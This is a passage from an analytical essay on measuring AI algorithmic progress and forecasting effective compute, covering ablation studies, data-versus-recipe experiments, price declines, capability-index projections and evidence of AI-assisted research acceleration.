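Even if the extrapolation is right, it explains less of the 2024 estimate than it seems to, because the two totals cover different periods. The 3,360× total is 11 years of growth at 2.1× a year, while the 22,000× total is 9.6 years at 2.83× a year, equivalent to a halving every 8 months. Over 11 years, the faster rate would give about 93,000×, which is 28 times the 3,360× total, instead of 6.5 times.

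Scale dependence also makes it impossible to divide all the credit between compute and algorithms. By the formulas above, switching from an LSTM to a Transformer gives a 15× gain at 10^16 FLOP and a 3,600× gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Counting the switch before the growth in compute credits the algorithm with 15×, while counting it afterward credits it with 3,600×. These differ by a factor of about 235, which required both the switch and the growth in compute.

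The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which old method serves as the reference. Suppose developers keep training the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer with ever more compute, without inventing anything new. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that their efficiency would appear to grow about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but would stay constant at 2× compared with ordinary Transformers. The useful reference for a forecast is the method developers use now.

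The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss on fixed data as fast as possible, provides another check at small scale. The starting point is a model built like the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates the contest's total gain over that baseline at roughly 30×, or about 1.6× a year if it represents progress from 2019 to 2026. The ablation study implies almost the same rate, 1.58× a year, at 10^18 FLOP, but the agreement is partly a coincidence because the 1.58× covers 2012 to 2023 and so includes the arrival of the Transformer. For 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover, the ablations imply a total gain of 2.85× and the speedrun 6.8×. Some of the contest's improvements work only at one model size, but the ablations probably also missed some real progress.

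### Separating data from model design

The ablations and the speedrun kept the training data fixed. In September 2026 Patel and Han published an experiment on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that varied it. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe (the design and training settings) and one public dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked on Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. Pairing each recipe with each dataset gives a seven-by-seven grid.

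Patel and Han trained models with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP and chose the best model size for each amount of compute. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks. They then calculated how much less compute a newer recipe or dataset needed to match an older one's score. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of improvements in data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of improvements in recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Better data accounted for about two-thirds of the combined gain on a log scale.

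Multiplying the two gains gives 44×, but the measured joint gain was 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores across the grid. But effects that add in scores don't necessarily multiply in compute savings, so 15× is the better figure for forecasting.

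The results are noisy, and each cell of the full grid comes from a single run. The Pile, a 2020s dataset of scientific papers, code, legal opinions and other text, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Models trained on the Pile may learn skills that OLMES doesn't test. One newer recipe also scored below GPT-2 at 10^19 FLOP, although it had a lower loss on educational web text. Patel and Han tuned the learning rate but few other settings, so they expect the true uncertainty for recipes to be larger than their error bars.

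The experiment's small scale could bias the data result either way. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run would use all of OpenWebText's roughly 9 billion tokens at 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, just above the largest budget tested. In bigger runs, developers would have to repeat OpenWebText, which would make it compare even worse with newer datasets. But poor text may also harm large models less, which would make careful filtering less valuable. In a larger study that Gundlach and colleagues cite, most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP.

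Model recipes probably contribute more than 3.7× at larger scales. Many innovations keep large runs stable or fit them into memory, and a run of 10^19 FLOP has neither problem. The experiment also leaves out synthetic data, new data from human experts, better tokenizers and all of post-training.

What counts as better data is also debatable. Gundlach estimates that a modern dataset lets a small GPT-2 model reach its original score with about a tenth of the tokens, but that better text explains only 2–4× of this reduction. The rest comes from using fresh text instead of repeating the same pages many times and from choosing a better amount of it, which are as much choices about training as improvements in data.

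### Comparing developers with each other

Progress that spreads through the whole field differs from an advantage that one company keeps. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, try to separate them with data on 809 models released from late 2022 to early 2025. Their regression is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

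where p is the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, after correcting for guessing. The period term captures progress shared by all developers, the developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, and the remainder is specific to each model. Dividing a term by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result turns it into a factor of compute. For the last period the term is 0.69, so shared progress since the first period was worth

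10^(0.69 ÷ 0.79) ≈ 7.5

The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, which makes the rate roughly 3.5× a year. But this estimate is fragile. The term for the middle period was already 0.70, so the regression shows no shared progress after that period. When Mertens and colleagues included only the major developers, shared progress fell to 2.2× and was not statistically distinguishable from no progress.

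Differences between developers were larger. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Some of these differences may reflect training data that resembles exam questions. Even within one company, after adjusting for release date, the model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as compute-efficient as the one at the 10th.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to compute. They compare Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, with GPT-4.5, which scored 85%. The improvement was 2.5 on the regression's scale. Compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and differences between developers 0.3, while GPT-4.5 lost 1.3 because it was less efficient than is typical of OpenAI's models.

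This result depends on an estimate of 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5, about 15 times the 2.6 × 10^26 estimated from its chips and training time. With the lower figure and the same coefficients, compute would add only 2.0 but remain the largest contributor, and the unexplained loss would shrink to 0.4. Mertens and colleagues found a similar pattern when they excluded the models whose compute estimates came from the same source as GPT-4.5's.

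Efficiency matters much more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed by the smallest model to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over the period. Shared progress and differences between developers contributed about equally to that fall. With small developers included, the fall was close to 8,000-fold.

They also found that, across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores and shared progress only a few percent. These percentages describe differences between models, many of which came out at about the same time, so they don't measure how much each factor contributed to progress over the years.

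### Post-training and catching up

Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, and Ho and colleagues' 2024 study covers only pretraining. Epoch AI cites a 2025 estimate by Ho and Berg that early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics benchmarks by as much as they would have with about 10 times more training compute. That improvement was a single step, not an annual rate, and it came with much higher inference costs.

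Estimates of catch-up progress include some of these post-training gains. To make such an estimate, a researcher picks a benchmark score, finds the model that had reached it with the least training compute by each date, and fits a line through those models. For models from 2023 to 2025, the training compute needed to reach a given score fell by an estimated median of 16× a year across score levels, and by a weighted average of about 60×.

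The method is very sensitive to individual models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that change over a year would imply that the compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. Picking the model with the least compute at each date also favors models whose compute estimates are too low.

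Catch-up is faster than progress at the frontier partly because followers can distill an existing model, while the developer of the best model has no stronger one to distill.

Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026 was that total training efficiency, including post-training, improves about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Ho points out that at 10× a year, DeepSeek V3's methods would be nearly a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, even though the two designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks better data and scale-dependent improvements explain much of the difference in efficiency, but is not sure that they explain all of it.

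### Prices at fixed performance

Prices are easier to observe than training compute. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell about 47% a quarter, or by a factor of 13 a year. For example, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost 30 cents a question with a reasoning model OpenAI released in January 2025, and 0.04 cents with one it released less than 18 months later.

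The cost of reaching a given score falls 75× a year when the score is first reached, but only 4.7× a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new capability until competition removes the premium. If so, part of the early price decline isn't technical progress, and extending the early rate would overstate future savings.

Falling prices for using AI models partly reflect cheaper hardware. To isolate the contribution of algorithms, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, looked at models with openly available weights. Any company can host these models, so competition should keep their prices close to costs. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices. The overall price of reaching a given score had fallen 5–10× a year. After these adjustments, the remaining fall, which they attributed to algorithms, was about 3× a year.

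This 3× is an improvement in inference, so its resemblance to Ho and colleagues' 2.83× for training is a coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation explains most of the inference improvement. As the largest models improve, the small models trained on their outputs improve too, so users can get the same quality from a smaller model. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured distillation's share.

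The same essay warns about double counting. Suppose a lab buys more chips and its utilization drops from 60% to 40%, then its engineers fix the software and bring utilization back to 60%. The lab could call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider who assumes constant utilization has already counted it as growth in compute. The essay suggests that such cases inflated a 2025 guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that algorithmic gains are about 4× a year.

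Training costs give a useful check on all these rates. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. By early 2026 the programmer Andrej Karpathy could train a model that matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. The essay proposes this breakdown:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning methods) × 2.5 (software that uses the chips better) × 8 (data) = 600

The individual factors are guesses chosen to fit the total. Excluding hardware, they come to 100× in seven years, or 1.9× a year. Ho's guess of 10× a year would have produced a ten-million-fold gain over the same period, so it doesn't describe pretraining at GPT-2's level.

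### Matching each number to its question

| Estimate | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| 2.83× a year (Ho and colleagues) | How fast did the pretraining compute needed for a given loss fall across published models from 2012 to 2023? |
| 7.9× in total (Gundlach and colleagues) | How much less compute does a small modern Transformer need than an LSTM? |
| 3,360× in total, 2.1× a year (Gundlach and colleagues) | How much more efficient than LSTMs were 2023 methods at 2023 compute, if the curves extend that far? |
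| 1.6× a year (Gundlach) | How fast did training methods improve for a small model on fixed data? |
| 1.57× a year (Patel and Han) | How much did public recipes and datasets together improve small models on easy benchmarks? |
| 7.5× in about 20 months (Mertens and colleagues) | How much did efficiency improve across developers on an exam-style test? |
| 10×, once (Ho and Berg) | How much training compute were early reasoning methods worth on science and mathematics tests? |
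| 16× to 60× a year | How fast does the compute needed to copy an existing capability fall? |
| 10× a year, range 2× to 50× (Ho, 2026) | How fast is all training improving, including post-training, in one expert's judgment? |
| 13× a year (Roodman and Bye) | How fast does the price of a given score fall for a customer? |
| 3× a year (*The Price of Progress*) | How much of the fall in inference prices is left after removing hardware and, as far as possible, competition? |

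The choice of test can affect the results as much as the choice of method. When Mertens and colleagues replaced MMLU-Pro with a test of difficult mathematics problems, shared progress rose from 7.5× to 11×, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models grew from 41× to 186×. Developers can choose data that improves a particular skill, so estimates based on benchmarks tend to show faster progress than those based on loss on ordinary text, and more of that progress comes from data.

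To turn an annual rate into a share of progress, take logarithms. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year. If software, meaning algorithms and data together, improves 2.83× a year, compute's share of the growth in effective compute is

ln 5 ÷ (ln 5 + ln 2.83) ≈ 61%

| Software progress per year | Compute's share | Software's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 78% | 22% |
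| 2.83× | 61% | 39% |
| 10× | 41% | 59% |

The rows for 1.57× and 2.83× cover pretraining only, and the row for 10× includes post-training. Applying Patel and Han's split to the middle row would give roughly 60% for compute, 25% for data and 15% for model design. The division between data and design is the least certain, because it comes from runs with about 50 million times less compute than Grok 4. Some of the software share also exists only because compute grew, so these percentages don't measure how much progress would remain if compute stopped growing.

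## How to project the three drivers forward together

To project effective compute, a forecaster chooses one growth rate for training compute and one for software, compounds both, and multiplies the results. Over four years, compute increases 39-fold if it grows 2.5× a year and 625-fold if it grows 5× a year. Software progress of 1.57×, 3× or 10× a year compounds to 6×, 81× or 10,000×. The products are:

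| Software progress per year | Compute grows 2.5× a year | Compute grows 5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 240× | 3,800× |
| 3× | 3,200× | 51,000× |
| 10× | 390,000× | 6.3 million× |

The highest figure is about 26,000 times the lowest. The choice of compute rate accounts for a factor of 16, and the choice of software rate for a factor of about 1,650, which is nearly three quarters of the spread on a log scale. Better forecasts of chip production and data-center construction would therefore narrow the range only a little.

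The rows estimate different quantities. The 1.57× rate covers small models on easy benchmarks, and the 3× rate is Ho and colleagues' figure for pretraining, rounded. The 10× rate is Ho's personal guess for all training, and its 80% interval compounds to between 16× and 6.3 million×. A forecaster who uses either lower rate still has to add an estimate of the gains from post-training.

The compute rates differ in the same way. The 5× rate is for the largest training runs, and the 2.5× rate is for chip sales. The slower rate limits labs once they can't take a bigger share of the world's chips.

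Data has no column of its own because the software rates already include better data. The quantity of data constrains the product.

### Correcting the product for dependence

Multiplying the two rates treats software progress as if it would continue at the same pace whatever happened to compute. But some methods save more compute in larger runs, so their contribution slows when compute growth slows. Let φ be the share of software progress, on a log scale, that comes from such methods, and suppose that software improves 3× a year while compute grows 5× a year. If compute grows by a factor g instead, the software rate becomes

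3^(1 − φ + φ × ln g ÷ ln 5)

Over four years, this gives:

| Scale-dependent share φ | Software gain, compute at 5× a year | Compute at 2.5× a year | Compute flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81× | 81× | 81× |
| 50% | 81× | 31× | 9× |
| 88% | 81× | 15× | 1.7× |

The 3,200× in the first table falls to about 1,200× if φ is 50% and to about 600× if φ is 88%. The 88% is the share Gundlach and colleagues attribute to two changes, mainly the move from LSTMs to Transformers, so it is probably too high for a forecast that starts from today's Transformers. Ho also points out in Epoch AI's newsletter that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

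A shortage of text lowers the product too. GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute implies about 56 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. Growing compute by 625× calls for 25 times as many tokens, or 1,400 trillion, but usable public text amounts to about 300 trillion effective tokens. If the developer stops at 300 trillion and puts the rest of the compute into a larger model, the 625× is worth only about 280× under the corrected scaling law, with both exponents rounded to 0.357. If repeating text adds nothing at this scale, the limit is about 100 trillion tokens and the 625× is worth about 70×. For the slower compute path, the 300 trillion limit leaves the 39× unchanged, and the 100 trillion limit reduces it to 23×.

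Synthetic data could fill the gap, but generating it uses compute. Suppose half of the training tokens are synthetic and the generator has N parameters, the same number as the model in training. For each synthetic token, the generator reads one token and writes one, which takes 4N FLOP, or 2N averaged over all the training tokens. Training takes 6N FLOP per token, so generation uses a quarter of the total compute, or less if the generator is smaller.

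Ignoring the compute used to train a teacher model also inflates the estimated rate of software progress. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. This is a 33-fold saving only if the teacher already exists. A developer who has to train the teacher first uses 103% of the teacher's compute in total. A forecast for the frontier should therefore not use a rate that includes much distillation.

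A new architecture pays off only if the available chips run it well. The computer scientist Sara Hooker called this the hardware lottery in a 2020 essay. She argued that a research idea can win because it suits existing hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks were one of her examples, since researchers had the main ideas decades before they had chips suited to large networks. The net gain from a design is

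saving in FLOP × new utilization ÷ old utilization

A design that needs a third of the FLOP but runs at 10% utilization instead of 40% takes a third longer to train, because its net gain is 3 × 10 ÷ 40 = 0.75. Mamba's scan had this utilization problem, and Mamba-2 fixed it. The risk is greater with custom chips because they adapt less easily to new designs, but AI-written kernels reduce it.

Compute, data and algorithms replace one another easily only while none is very scarce. At the best split of a compute budget, a developer can make up for 1% fewer tokens with about 1% more parameters. In the example with 300 trillion tokens, the data penalty is three times as large as the size penalty, so making up for the same shortfall takes 3% more parameters. With 100 trillion tokens, it takes almost 7%. Better algorithms replace compute most easily when a developer is reproducing an ability that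 an existing model has. Mertens and colleagues expect progress at the frontier to slow significantly if compute growth slows and algorithms have to make up the difference.

### From effective compute to capability

To measure what a model can do, rather than its effective compute, forecasters often use Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. ECI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can rank models tested on different benchmarks. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version with better-justified error estimates.

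Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The table sets some of the scores that Epoch AI has published beside a line that starts at o1-mini and rises 14 points a year:

| Model | Date | ECI | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | 145 |
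| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 | 153 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 165 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167 |

The scores come from different editions of the index, so differences of a point or two mean little. Claude Fable 5.2 is a clearer exception, arriving about six months ahead of this line. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also note that it scored above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

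To convert the projection into points, assume that the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and that 5× growth in compute plus software progress produced the 14 points a year. The conversion then depends on the software rate:

| Software progress per year | Points per tenfold growth in effective compute | Points in four years if compute slows to 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
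| 1.57× | 15.6 | 37 |
| 3× | 11.9 | 42 |
| 10× | 8.2 | 46 |

If compute kept growing 5× a year, every row would give 56 points. Software rates that compound to a 1,650-fold difference over four years give capability forecasts only nine points apart, because a higher rate also means each past tenfold gain added fewer points. This holds only if the forecaster uses the same rate to convert past gains into points and to project future gains. Converting at 1.57× and then projecting at 10× would give 87 points.

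The conversion is much less certain. If each tenfold gain were worth only what the 6-point trend implies, the last column would range from 16 to 20 points. Training compute grew about 5× a year both before and after reasoning models arrived, so its growth rate could not have been used to predict which of the two trends would apply. The assumption of 5× also fits the recent period poorly, because some of the best models, including GPT-5, used less training compute than their predecessors. If compute contributed less to the 14 points than the calculation assumes, a slowdown in compute would also lower the projection by fewer points.

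### Why a trend in inputs does not fix a date

Suppose a forecaster believes that some ability will appear at a score of 200, which is 26 points above Claude Fable 5.2. Reaching that score would take 1.9 years at 14 points a year, 2.5 years at the 10.4 points a year of the slower 3× case, and 4.3 years at 6 points a year. If the ability needs a score of 210 instead, it would arrive another 8 to 20 months later. Nobody has a tested table matching scores to real-world abilities, so the choice of 200 is itself a guess.

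A single index also hides differences between skills. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra led the overall index in September 2026 and set a record of 170 on the mathematics version, but it scored 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

The differences are larger for work that no program can check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long a skilled person would need. This length, called the time horizon, has doubled every four to seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated this measurement with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models continued to improve exponentially on some tasks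 but were weaker where judgment mattered. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An input trend that predicts coding ability well could therefore be off by years in predicting how well models choose a research direction.

Bengio and colleagues consider several paths to 2030 plausible: AI progress could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically.

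### How earlier forecasts did

In 2024 Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030. GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so training compute would have to grow about 3.5× a year to reach the forecast size by the end of 2030. The forecast can still come true, and its assumptions about supply have held up well, since companies found the money, power and chips for data centers of close to a gigawatt. In a 2025 study for Google DeepMind, Epoch AI again judged that the bottlenecks to scaling through 2030 could probably be overcome.

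The largest training runs have nevertheless grown more slowly than the 4× a year that the 2024 study examined. Compute for the largest run less than doubled between Grok 4 in mid-2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, though either estimate could be off by a factor of two or more. Labs had enough chips for larger runs but used them for experiments, post-training and serving customers. Epoch was right about how much compute would exist, but it was a mistake to read its study of what was feasible as a prediction of what labs would do.

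Epoch AI finds that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon by 40% that October. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, remarks on the irony that the faster trend began while people were talking about a wall. Many people claimed in late 2024 that pretraining had stalled, and they had a point, since OpenAI followed GPT-4.5 with a smaller model that relied more on post-training. But the claim failed as a forecast of AI progress because they misjudged algorithms. They did not expect reinforcement learning to add so much to a model of a given size.

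Other forecasters have made the same kind of mistake. Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines originally put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050, and Epoch AI cites an argument that this may have been over a decade too late because she underestimated software progress. Better filtering also invalidated Villalobos and colleagues' 2022 forecast of when high-quality text would run out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's later estimate for Anthropic.

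These cases are few, and people remember failed pessimism about AI more readily while progress is fast. The cases still justify a forecast range that extends further above the central software rate than below it. But they don't justify choosing the 10× row, because we can infer little about the size of an error from its direction.

### AI-assisted research as feedback

All the projections so far hold the rate of software progress constant. If AI systems help find new algorithms, better systems raise that rate, which produces better systems sooner.

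The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

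According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. The 1.4 figure could mean that Anthropic had understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

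Readers can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company had a reason to hide details that would help competitors, and METR says it could state its main conclusions freely. Some acceleration is likely, since internal models the public had not seen raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, but how much of it is due to AI is much less certain. Some independent support comes from OpenAI, where Epoch AI found that contributors to the Codex codebase merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

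Doubling the overall pace takes far more than doubling researchers' speed. If training compute keeps growing 5× a year, software has to supply the whole increase. If software had been improving by a factor s a year, its progress has to speed up by

2 + ln 5 ÷ ln s

on a log scale. That is 3.5 times for s = 3 and 2.7 times for s = 10. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a range of about 2 to 3. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labor, so labor has to speed up by the square of the required factor, or 4 to 9 times in Cotra's range. Cotra raises this to about 10 because researchers use up easy ideas sooner when they work faster. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12.

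An earlier note by METR (2026) estimated that a researcher speedup of only about 3.5 times would be needed to double research and development output. The two figures are compatible because the note does not count growth in compute as part of what has to double.

Whether the feedback can sustain itself depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With r = 1.2, doubling the effort makes software 2.3 times as efficient. The same chips can then run 2.3 times as many AI researchers, which is more than enough for the next doubling of effort. With r = 0.8, software becomes only 1.7 times as efficient, which is too little for the next doubling, so progress slows.

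Tadepalli estimates r by dividing the growth of inference efficiency, 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, by the growth of research staff, 0.86, which gives 1.07 with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. AI also has to take over new kinds of research tasks quickly enough, or the remaining human work will limit the pace of progress. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, though he warns against reading that figure as a probability. This forecast, too, depends mostly on the software rate. The share was 0% among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fastest fifth.

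Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments. The need for that compute is the main argument that the feedback will run into a limit. OpenAI researcher Alex Paino says many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale," so even a million AI researchers would have to wait for large experiments to finish. If software gains come mainly from scaling up a few methods, as Gundlach and colleagues found, more research effort with fixed compute would achieve little. Ho considers a large acceleration unlikely for these reasons, but still puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%.

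However, better data and training environments may not need ever-larger runs, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The Anthropic result is weaker evidence on this point than it seems. METR showed that compute grew no faster than before, but it was still growing, so Anthropic never had to improve its models with a fixed supply. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks.

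Progress may also depend on how well millions of virtual researchers can divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results, as Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report listed by Epoch AI. If a tenth of a project's work has to happen in sequence, no number of copies can make the project more than ten times faster. AI researchers can also think faster than people, which speeds up some of the sequential work, but thinking faster doesn't shorten a training run. The limits of parallel work are therefore a better reason to expect a milder acceleration than to expect none.

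A forecaster can include feedback as a scenario without assuming that it compounds. If the whole field's pace stayed at twice the earlier rate, four years would bring 112 ECI points instead of 56. That is more than three times the 37 points gained between o1-mini and Claude Fable 5.2, so it extends the scale far beyond anything researchers have tested. The scenario is more useful for one or two years.

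### Observations that should change the forecast

| Observation | Raise the forecast if | Lower the forecast if |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run by the end of 2028 | Above 3 × 10^28 FLOP | Below 8 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Growth in quarterly chip sales, in computing power | Above 4× over a year | Below 1.5× over a year |
| Patel and Han's comparison of old and new methods, repeated at 10^22 FLOP | Six-year gain above 100× | Six-year gain still near 15× |
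| Synthetic text in a 70-billion-parameter model, at equal total compute | Matches twice as much natural text | No better than repetition |
| Best ECI score in November 2027 | Above 195 | Below 181 |
| METR-style estimate of acceleration across all developers | Above 2× | Below 1.2× |
| AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff find useful | At least one in four | Still none by the end of 2027 |

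The thresholds are judgments, but most follow from the rates above. Starting from GPT-6 Astra, compute growth of 5× a year would lead to a training run of about 3.5 × 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028, compared with about 7 × 10^27 at 2.5× a year. A year earlier, the two paths would differ by only 2.4 times, which is within the error of many compute estimates. For the comparison of methods, 1.57× a year compounds to 15× over six years and 3× a year to 729×, so 100× is roughly the midpoint on a log scale. An ECI score of 181 would put the frontier back on the trend of 14 points a year, while 195 would mean a gain of 21 points in a year, or 1.5 times the trend.

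A single new model shouldn't change the forecast much, because developers release models at irregular intervals and benchmarks no longer distinguish the best models once their scores approach the maximum. Two or three developers passing a threshold would be better evidence.

The most informative case would be a leading lab that gained at least 14 ECI points in a year while its total compute grew by less than 1.5×, without copying a stronger model. That would show that research can replace compute growth at the frontier. If the lab instead gained fewer than 6 points despite heavy use of AI researchers, compute would be the more likely bottleneck, and the flat-compute column in the scale-dependence table would become the better guide.
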